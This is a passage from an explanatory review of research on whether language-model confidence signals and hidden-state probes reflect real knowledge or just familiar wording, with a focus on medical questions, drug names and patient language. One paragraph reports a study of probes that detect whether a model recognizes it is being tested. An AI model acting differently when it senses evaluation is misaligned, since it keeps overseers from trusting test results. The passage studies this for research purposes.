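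A probe might detect that the question's terms are familiar, or that the model has begun to retrieve information. Retrieval is closer to knowledge, but the model may be retrieving the wrong information.

### A nearly perfect probe and a word count

In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) measured how much of a very successful probe's performance could be explained by question wording. The study concerns answerability, or whether a question has a definite answer. Wagner gave each of five models up to 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions from the SelfAware test set.

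Wagner trained simple classifiers on two kinds of input. One was answer confidence, measured by the average token probability of the answer and the model's uncertainty about its first token. The other was the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The table gives their AUROCs:

| Model | Correctness, from answer confidence | Correctness, from hidden state | Answerability, from answer confidence | Answerability, from hidden state |
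|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.99 |

Question wording may explain part of the models' almost perfect detection of unanswerable questions in the last column. Their confidence does not reflect this detection, and a word count with no access to any model reached 0.87. SelfAware takes its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources, and many of the unanswerable ones are philosophical, so a classifier can do well by recognizing the type of question. The probe did better than the word count, but part of that advantage may come from hidden states being a richer summary of the text.

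The answerability probe also gave little warning of wrong answers, although it separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones. On a standardized scale, Gemma's average score was 0.90 for questions it got right, 0.86 for answerable questions it got wrong and −0.90 for unanswerable ones. The result was similar when Wagner left all the wrongly answered questions out of training, so the training labels didn't cause the similarity between the scores for right and wrong answers.

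Wagner then used CREPE, a set of real questions from the online forum Reddit. About a quarter of them rest on a false premise (a hypothetical example is "Why do antibiotics cure flu?"). Since the questions with and without false premises come from the same forum and period, wording is a much weaker clue to which kind a question is. Each model processed 500 questions of each kind.

| Signal | AUROC for false premises, across the five models |
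|---|---|
| Word count | 0.59 |
| Classifier trained on answer confidence | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking the model to check the premise | 0.43–0.67 |
| Trained probe | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference between average hidden states | 0.74–0.78 |

The trained probe's AUROC fell by more than a quarter, but its margin over the word count hardly changed, from 0.10 to 0.12 on SelfAware to 0.10 to 0.14 on the Reddit questions. These margins aren't strictly comparable, because a score near 1 has little room to rise. Still, they suggest that most of the AUROC the probe lost had come from question wording, and that a modest signal remained.

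Even a modest signal can be useful. When Wagner told Llama-3.1-8B to point out false assumptions, it objected to 74% of the questions with false premises but also to 57% of the sound ones. When Wagner gave that instruction only for the 35% of questions the probe rated most likely to have a false premise, the model objected to 42% of the questions with false premises and 14% of the sound ones. If a quarter of questions have false premises, as in CREPE, half of the model's objections would be justified, compared with 30% without the probe. Some justified objections would still include a wrong correction.

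Wagner also tested a rule that lets a model answer only if its answer confidence and answerability score are both high enough. The rule had to stop at least 85% of answers to unanswerable questions and half of the wrong answers to answerable ones. In a small sample of 16 right answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the rule kept 12, a threshold on answer confidence alone kept five, and a single score that combined the two signals kept 13.

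### Old but obscure facts

Many tests of factual knowledge compare questions about well-known older facts with questions about events after the model's training data ended. The model answers only the older ones correctly, so a probe can predict its errors just by detecting a recent year in the question.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* introduces ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions designed to break this link. It covers 143 well-known older facts, 488 recent ones and 153 that are old but obscure, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answer (Rod Steiger) was probably in the training data, but small models often miss it. Qwen3-1.7B got 62% of the well-known facts right, 33% of the obscure ones and 20% of the recent ones.

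The study compares each probe with the strongest of four baselines that don't use hidden states:

- a word count of the question
- simple features of the text, such as its length
- those features plus the question's subject
- all of these plus the category of well-known, obscure or recent

The last two baselines also use labels from the question set, so they aren't purely surface baselines. The category label in effect gives the baseline an estimate of the question's difficulty, so a probe has to detect something about the individual question to beat it.

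Qwen3-1.7B's probe predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best baseline on all the questions, and 2.5 points less accurately on the obscure ones. The small overall gain held up across repeated random samples of the questions, but the difference on the obscure ones could be due to chance. On this evidence, the probe's predictions relied mostly on information about the questions rather than about the model.

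Results from another model were very different. The study also used two sets of trivia, PopQA and TriviaQA, with equal numbers of questions that the model got right and wrong. The table shows how much more accurate the probe was than the best baseline, with the range over 30 random samples:

| Trivia set | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | +4.4 points (2.1 to 6.5) | +24.9 points (20.6 to 29.0) |
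| TriviaQA | +9.6 points (5.1 to 13.8) | +21.3 points (19.5 to 22.9) |

Llama often declines to answer, including on 63% of the PopQA questions, so its probe might have been predicting refusals. But its margins were still 20.8 and 17.7 points when refusals were excluded. On question sets it wasn't trained on, Llama's probe kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, while the probes for Qwen and for Gemma 2 2B lost all of theirs.

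Size doesn't explain the gap, since the larger Qwen3-4B had a margin of only 5.8 points on PopQA. The study suggests that the gap comes from Llama's training, which included a stage that taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. This is plausible, but the two families differ in many other ways. Whatever the cause, a finding that wording explains one model's probe results may not hold for another model.

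### A signal that wording barely explains

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against an explanation based only on wording. The researchers had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, then showed it each answer, asked whether the answer was correct and let it answer again. Their probe read the hidden state at the line break just after the first answer. Their surface baseline used 100 word features from the question, 100 from the answer, and the length of each.

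| What the classifier predicts | Surface baseline (AUROC) | Probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model endorses its first answer | 0.564 | 0.986 |
| Whether it changes its answer | 0.564 | 0.921 |
| Whether its second answer is right | 0.585 | 0.614 |

The probe's last two figures cover only questions the model first got wrong, and the final figure covers only those where the model also changed its answer.

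An experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers replaced the numbers representing the answer's words with averages but left the question intact. The model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones almost disappeared, with d′ falling from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break brought d′ back to 0.89. The model had the question's wording throughout, so the wording can't explain either change.

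However, none of the three predictions concerns whether the first answer was right. The near-perfect score is for predicting the model's own verdict, and Gemma endorsed 68% of its wrong answers, so Lu's finding that probes can track endorsement instead of correctness applies here. The probe barely beat the surface baseline when predicting whether the second answer would be right. It did better in some other tests, scoring 0.774 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.81 to 0.86 when Gemma corrected wrong answers that the researchers had supplied.

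The surface baseline was also weak because its 100 word features can't represent most of the thousands of names in trivia questions. A score of 0.564 rules out crude cues such as length and common words, but a model's familiarity with particular names could still contribute.

### Controls beyond the surface baseline

When any surface baseline fails, its classifier may have been too simple to use a cue that is obvious in the hidden state. For example, a small word-count classifier can't identify "Michael Jordan" as a famous name unless the name appears in its training questions, but the name appears many times in a language model's training data. Researchers therefore also change the questions.

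One method is to test the probe on questions with different wording. Wagner applied Gemma's SelfAware probe to factual questions about real and invented countries, which have almost nothing in common with philosophical puzzles. The probe's AUROC was 0.76, and a probe trained on the country questions scored 0.64 on SelfAware. The SelfAware probes also scored 0.65 to 0.70 on the Reddit questions. Some of what the probes learned carries over between these sets, though much less than the original scores of 0.97 to 0.99 suggest. Testing on a different set rules out cues found only in the original set, but a probe could still rely on cues that both sets share.

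Another method keeps the sentence fixed and changes only the name. Wagner did this with questions about capitals, official languages and currencies. For capitals, internal signals separated known from unknown cases with an AUROC of 0.98 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.80 in Qwen2.5-3B, while answer confidence stayed near 0.5. The wording can't explain this separation, but the familiarity of the name could. Wagner checked 30 groups of questions in which a measure of the names' prominence didn't separate known from unknown cases, and Gemma's AUROC was still 0.96. Prominence is therefore an unlikely explanation, although it is only a rough guide to how familiar a name is to a model.

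The strictest control compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so the wording and difficulty are identical. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, used this control on a 2.6-billion-parameter model that solves logic puzzles. The study applied a probe to the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, before any answer appeared.

On the first set of puzzles, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probability. On a second set, token probability combined with simple features of the question did about as well as the probe, so difficulty could have explained much of the result. But when one attempt at a puzzle succeeded and another failed, the probe scored the successful attempt higher 74% of the time, which difficulty can't explain because the puzzle was the same. A language model trained to judge the same 48 tokens did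 about as well, so much of the information was also in the visible text. On school mathematics problems, the results were too uncertain to show whether the signal existed.

This control can't be used on a probe that reads only the question, because it gives every attempt at a question the same score. Researchers can instead keep the question and change the model. Kadavath and colleagues did this by comparing two models trained on different text, and found only a modest advantage for self-prediction. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on new facts, and its judgement of what it could answer got worse as its knowledge grew.

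A probe's results also depend on the wording of the prompts used to build it. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied probes for whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Noël built each probe from the difference between average hidden states and kept the tasks the same, but introduced them in 36 different ways. Larger models scored higher with one introduction (correlation 0.94) and lower with another (−0.82). Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation.

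Noël also scored the hidden states along directions that carried no information about testing, and these reproduced a substantial part of the published results. The study doesn't cover factual knowledge, but some knowledge probes use the same construction. Researchers could check them the same way, by varying the prompts and reporting how well an irrelevant direction performs.

### When familiarity is good evidence

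Familiarity is often good evidence of knowledge. Text that frequently mentions a disease usually states many facts about it, so a model that has seen the name many times has had more chances to learn those facts. The people in the arithmetic experiments relied on familiarity, and their quick choices were mostly right. A hospital may not care whether a warning relies on familiarity, as long as the warning works.

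In the example of infections and kidney disorders, the hospital could send every kidney question to a specialist. This would catch 70 of the model's 80 errors, though the specialist would also have to check 30 right answers. The hospital wouldn't need a probe, since a list of words would identify the kidney questions with any model, and doctors could see why a question had been flagged.

The signal becomes misleading when the questions change. Suppose doctors already know the usual treatments for common infections and ask the model only about unusual cases, such as a patient with several drug allergies. The model might be right 60% of the time, but the signal would still indicate 90% because the words are as familiar as before. Like the participants who thought they would recognize Yale's state, the model would be familiar with the terms but lack reliable knowledge of the answer. Recalibrating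 the signal to 60% would correct the average, but it wouldn't help anyone find the errors because every question would have the same score.

High scores on ordinary exam questions can't rule out this failure, because famous diseases and well-known facts tend to appear together. A better test would include little-known facts about common diseases and well-known facts about rare ones. A signal that tracks familiarity with the disease would be too high on the first kind and too low on the second, while one that tracks knowledge would follow the model's accuracy on both.

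## Separating familiar wording from knowledge in medical questions

British patients call infectious mononucleosis "glandular fever", and some older textbooks call it "Pfeiffer's disease". A model that knows which virus causes the illness should answer correctly whichever name appears in the question. If it answers correctly each time but its confidence signal is lower for "Pfeiffer's disease", the signal depends partly on the name.

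Many drugs and diseases have several names, so researchers can change a question's wording while keeping its meaning. The variety of names also makes it risky to rely on a signal that has only been tested on exams, because exam questions mostly use clinical terms and generic drug names, while patients often use everyday words and brand names.

### Well-known drugs and little-known facts

A model can also know a drug's name well without knowing an important fact about it. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, measured how unevenly texts cover facts about the same drug. For each of 574 drugs, they took three conditions that it treats and three contraindications, which are conditions that make it dangerous to take. For example, the common antibiotic ciprofloxacin can worsen myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. They then checked how often different sources named these conditions:

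| Source | Uses named | Contraindications named |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3% | 9.8% |
| Research abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% |
| Official US drug labels (472 drugs) | 23.7% | 22.9% |

The comparison is within each drug, so a drug's popularity can't explain the difference. Models showed a similar gap in accuracy. Accuracy on uses rose from 31.5% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested to 49.8% for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. Accuracy on contraindications never exceeded 27.2%, compared with 20% for guessing.

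Sparse coverage is probably only part of the cause. Even when Wikipedia named the fact, the largest model was right on 84% of uses but 40% of contraindications.

A signal that depended only on a drug's name would be equally high for questions about its uses and its contraindications. Rayeed and colleagues didn't test any internal signals, but they let models choose "Not enough information to tell". Qwen2.5-7B chose it on 51% of contraindication questions and 22% of questions about uses, so something other than the drug's name affected its choice. That could have been a lack of knowledge or the difference in question type.

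### Brand names and generic names

In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced generic drug names with brand names in 378 MedQA and 348 MedMCQA questions. This usually meant replacing a common word with a rare one. The median generic name appeared about 137,000 times in Dolma, a large open collection of training text, while the median brand name appeared about 700 times.

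| Model | Original questions | With brand names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 87.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.1% | 81.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 76.6% | 69.7% |
| Phi-3-medium | 65.4% | 56.9% |

The larger models could match brand names to generic names more than 97% of the time, but they still sometimes changed their answers when a question used one name instead of the other.

The researchers suspected that the models had memorized exam questions. They reported a 99% overlap with Dolma for the MedQA test set and 34% for MedMCQA. But accuracy fell more on MedMCQA, the opposite of what would be expected from memorization alone. MedMCQA questions are much shorter, so changing one name alters a larger share of the question, which may explain the larger drop.

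There seems to be no published repeat of this experiment on newer models, so the size of the drop today is unknown. Later work shows that models use different drug names with different users. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), answers that mentioned the antidepressant sertraline included the brand name Zoloft 16.5% of the time when the user was a clinician and 35.3% of the time when people were asking for themselves. This doesn't show whether the models' advice depends on which name the user chooses.

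### Names that suggest an answer

Some drug names contain clues to the answer, so a model can seem to know a drug when it is only interpreting the name. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (Li, Cai et al., 2025) tested eight models on the ingredients of 220 traditional Chinese medicines. Most answers were wrong. For a capsule named after saiga antelope horn, one model listed only the horn, although the recipe has ten ingredients. It also listed licorice, a very common ingredient, for 153 of the medicines, when only 55 contain it.

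Li and colleagues also asked the models whether lists of ingredients matched the medicine. Half the lists were wrong, but four of the eight models answered yes every time. Giving one of these four models entries from the official Chinese pharmacopoeia raised its accuracy from 50% to 82%. The prompt also included a warning not to take names literally, which may account for some of the improvement. All the models were small or old, so newer ones may do better.

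Western drug names contain clues too, because many endings indicate a drug class. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) invented drug names such as "dimicillin", which combines a meaningless stem with the ending of ampicillin and other penicillins. Models often described these drugs as if they were real. They were generally more cautious about names such as "dimiglimto", whose parts are both meaningless. These invented names show which part of a word prompts the answer, unlike the questions about the imaginary Glianorex.

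The researchers then changed the stem, the ending or both in 653 real drug names. They measured how much of a model's response to a name came from its ending:

ending's share = (P(real ending only) − P(neither real)) / (P(full real name) − P(neither real))

Here P is the probability the model gives to the drug's correct definition. Suppose P is 0.90 for ampicillin, 0.80 for dimicillin and 0.10 for dimiglimto. The ending's share is (0.80 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 88%, so the model has shown little knowledge of ampicillin beyond its class.

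In *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), the research institute Ai2 summarizes the results for its open model Olmo 3. For 12% to 18% of drugs, depending on the type of question, the model's responses were based mainly on the ending of the drug's name. For another 51% to 59%, it responded to the real name much as it did to a meaningless one.

Ai2 adds that the model relied more on name endings for drugs that were rarer in its training data. The evidence for this is weak, with a correlation of −0.21 on multiple-choice questions and close to zero on open-ended ones.

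To find where the ending of a drug's name takes effect, Mo and colleagues copied individual hidden states from a run with a real ending into a run with a meaningless one. The copied state mattered most at the last token of the drug's name in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. Many probes use the hidden state at that last prompt token, so a probe could be detecting a familiar ending, although Mo and colleagues didn't test any probes.

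### Patients' own words

Everyday language can change a model's answer even when the medical facts stay the same. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a language model retell 1,000 MedQA cases in three ways: in clinical language, as a patient with money and work problems, and as a patient who talks about family and tradition and uses bodily metaphors. Twelve open models averaged 63.5% accuracy on the clinical versions, 54.6% on the second and 53.1% on the third.

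In one case, a patient with a form of dementia says they don't see "phantoms or spirits", which is written as "no hallucinations" in the clinical version. Eight of 11 models chose the right diagnosis for the clinical version, but with the patient's wording, eight wrongly chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes hallucinations.

When the models first rewrote the patient's account in clinical language, the gap fell from 9.8 to 4.7 points. At least some of the original errors therefore came from how the models read the account, not from a lack of medical knowledge. But rewriting also introduced errors, and 34% of the rewritten accounts included an age the patient hadn't given.

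These retellings can't isolate the effect of wording because the patients' versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones and usually added details, such as a home remedy. Three doctors checked 300 retellings and found no missing or altered facts, but an extra detail can still change a diagnosis.

Even close synonyms can have different associations in text. *Counting Clues* (2025) describes a program that chooses a diagnosis by counting how often each candidate appears near the patient's symptoms in text. "Throbbing headache" never appeared near the right diagnosis, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Adding three synonyms, including "pounding headache", moved that diagnosis from fourth place to first. A language model generalizes better than a word count, but it learns from similar text.

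### Answers that change with the wording

If a model's answer depends on the wording, asking a question once can't show whether the model knows the fact. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took questions that models had answered wrongly and asked them again in 30 paraphrases, with varied instructions and randomness settings. Some errors disappeared in at least one version, and the rest persisted in all of them. Among questions a model could sometimes answer, the median success rate across paraphrases was only 17% for a Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model. About ten paraphrases were enough to sort most questions the same way as all 30.

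Counting a single correct answer as knowledge would be a mistake on multiple-choice exams, because someone guessing among four options would get at least one of ten attempts right 94% of the time. Requiring eight correct answers out of ten would exclude almost all guessers, and asking for written answers would help further.

Facts that a model gets right under only some wordings need a separate group, because otherwise an evaluation can underrate a good signal of what the model knows. Suppose a model answers correctly when a question uses a drug's generic name but wrongly when it uses the brand name, and the signal falls with the brand name. If the researcher labelled the fact "known" from the generic version alone, that drop would count as a false alarm even though it correctly warned of a wrong answer.

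Hidden states also vary with wording. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, measured how far these states moved when a question's phrasing, format, context or language changed. After they removed shifts common to all facts, the average stability score for Qwen2.5-7B on factual questions corresponded to a shift about one and a half times the typical distance between the states for two different facts of the same kind.

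Among questions that Qwen2.5-7B first answered correctly, its accuracy on changed versions of those questions was 84% when its hidden states were stable and 66% when they weren't. The study covered general facts and mathematics, so the figures may differ for medicine.

### A test that crosses wording with knowledge

To separate the two influences on a signal, researchers can ask about both known and unknown facts in both common and rare wording. The table shows invented average signals for the four combinations:

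| | Common wording | Rare wording |
|---|---|---|
| Known fact | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Unknown fact | 0.70 | 0.40 |

With either wording, the signal is 0.20 higher for known facts. For either kind of fact, it is 0.30 higher with common wording.

An ordinary test set would hide this, because the facts a model knows tend to involve common words. Suppose 80% of the known facts and 20% of the unknown ones use common wording. The average signals are then:

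known = 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.84

unknown = 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.46

The raw gap is 0.38, but only 0.20 of it reflects knowledge. The other 0.18 comes from wording, and equals the 0.30 effect of common wording multiplied by the 0.60 difference in how often it appears with known and unknown facts. A surface baseline that detected only whether the wording was common would have an AUROC of 0.80 on this set. If common wording appeared equally often with known and unknown facts, the baseline's AUROC would be 0.50.

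The invented signal is also higher for unknown facts in common wording (0.70) than for known facts in rare wording (0.60), so no single threshold would separate known from unknown facts.

### Choosing the questions

The first step is to find pairs of names that differ greatly in how often they appear in text. Researchers can count them in open collections such as Dolma, or use the probabilities a model gives to the words, as *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) does to estimate how familiar a statement is. The more common name should be the brand name in some pairs and the generic name in others, because otherwise a signal that reacts to brand names would seem to react to rare words. Existing exams are of little use for this balancing, since Gallifant and colleagues could make 1,442 swaps from generic to brand names but only 29 in the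 other direction.

The model also has to know that both names mean the same thing, which researchers can check in a separate conversation. A model that has never learned the name "Pfeiffer's disease" may fail a question about it despite knowing a lot about glandular fever. Names that reveal the answer are also unsuitable. The ending of "ampicillin" shows that the drug is a penicillin, so the name is unsuitable for a question about drug class, but it could be used in a question about the right dose for a newborn.

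Two doctors should then check that each swap keeps the clinical meaning. Gallifant and colleagues had to remove brand names for drug combinations, creams that replaced injected drugs, and substances such as insulin that the body also makes. They started with 2,271 generic drugs and ended with 525 usable pairs.

Rewriting a question in everyday wording needs even more care. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) points out that real patients' questions are often short and leave out important facts. A fair rewrite of the question about the man with painful urination could change "dysuria" to "it burns when I pee", but would have to keep the negative culture and the recent unprotected sex. It should also keep the question's tone. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) varies plain language and positive or negative framing separately, because a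 hopeful question might lead a model to a different answer.

The questions should cover both known and unknown facts about each drug. The LABEL data could supply many of these, since they pair a drug's uses with its less familiar contraindications. Researchers would need to phrase questions about uses and contraindications as similarly as possible and balance the two types across known and unknown facts. Otherwise, the signal could separate known from unknown facts based on words such as "treats" and "avoid".

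Finally, researchers should ask about each fact about ten times with the common name and ten times with the rare one, varying only the wording around the name. They should score the two sets separately and accept either name in the answer. If they train a probe, they must keep all versions of a fact together, in either the training set or the test set.

### Reading the results

The facts that a model gets right with both names, or wrong with both, show how wording affects the signal when the answer's correctness stays the same:

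| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Higher for known facts, same for both wordings | The signal tracks knowledge, or something closely linked to it |
| Higher for known facts and for common wording | The signal mixes knowledge with familiarity |
| Higher for common wording only | The signal tracks familiarity |
| Higher for known facts, but only in common wording | The signal can't be trusted on rare names |

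A signal that reflects both knowledge and familiarity with the wording can still be useful. The hospital could set a separate threshold for rare wording, or replace rare names with common ones before measuring the signal. Neither change would help if the signal reflected only familiarity.

Facts that the model gets right under only one wording need separate treatment, because a good signal should change along with the answer. The invented averages from the crossed test give:

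| Model's answer | Common wording | Rare wording | Change in signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with both | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| Wrong with both | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| Right with common wording only | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| Right with rare wording only | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.10 |

The 0.50 fall in the third row overstates how well the signal warns that the answer has become wrong, because the signal would have fallen by 0.30 even if the answer had stayed right. In the last row, the signal falls even though the answer has changed from wrong to right.

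When wording changes the answer, adjusting the threshold isn't enough. The hospital could ask the model the question under each name and send it to a doctor if the answers differ. It could also have the model rewrite the question in clinical language, as long as someone checks the rewrite for invented details.

No published study seems to run this full design on medical questions, although one may exist. Mishra and colleagues came closest when they probed 500 MedQA questions in four writing styles, but they supplied the answers and didn't cross common and rare names with known and unknown facts.

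Two of their results show why the full design is needed. For one model, the best threshold for separating right from wrong answers ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across the writing styles, so a threshold chosen for textbook language could fail badly on patients' language. In all 16 combinations of model and style, the probe's AUROC was at least as high for rare diseases as for common ones. Familiarity could still affect the signal, because lowering it by 0.30 for every answer about a rare disease would leave the AUROC for rare diseases unchanged.
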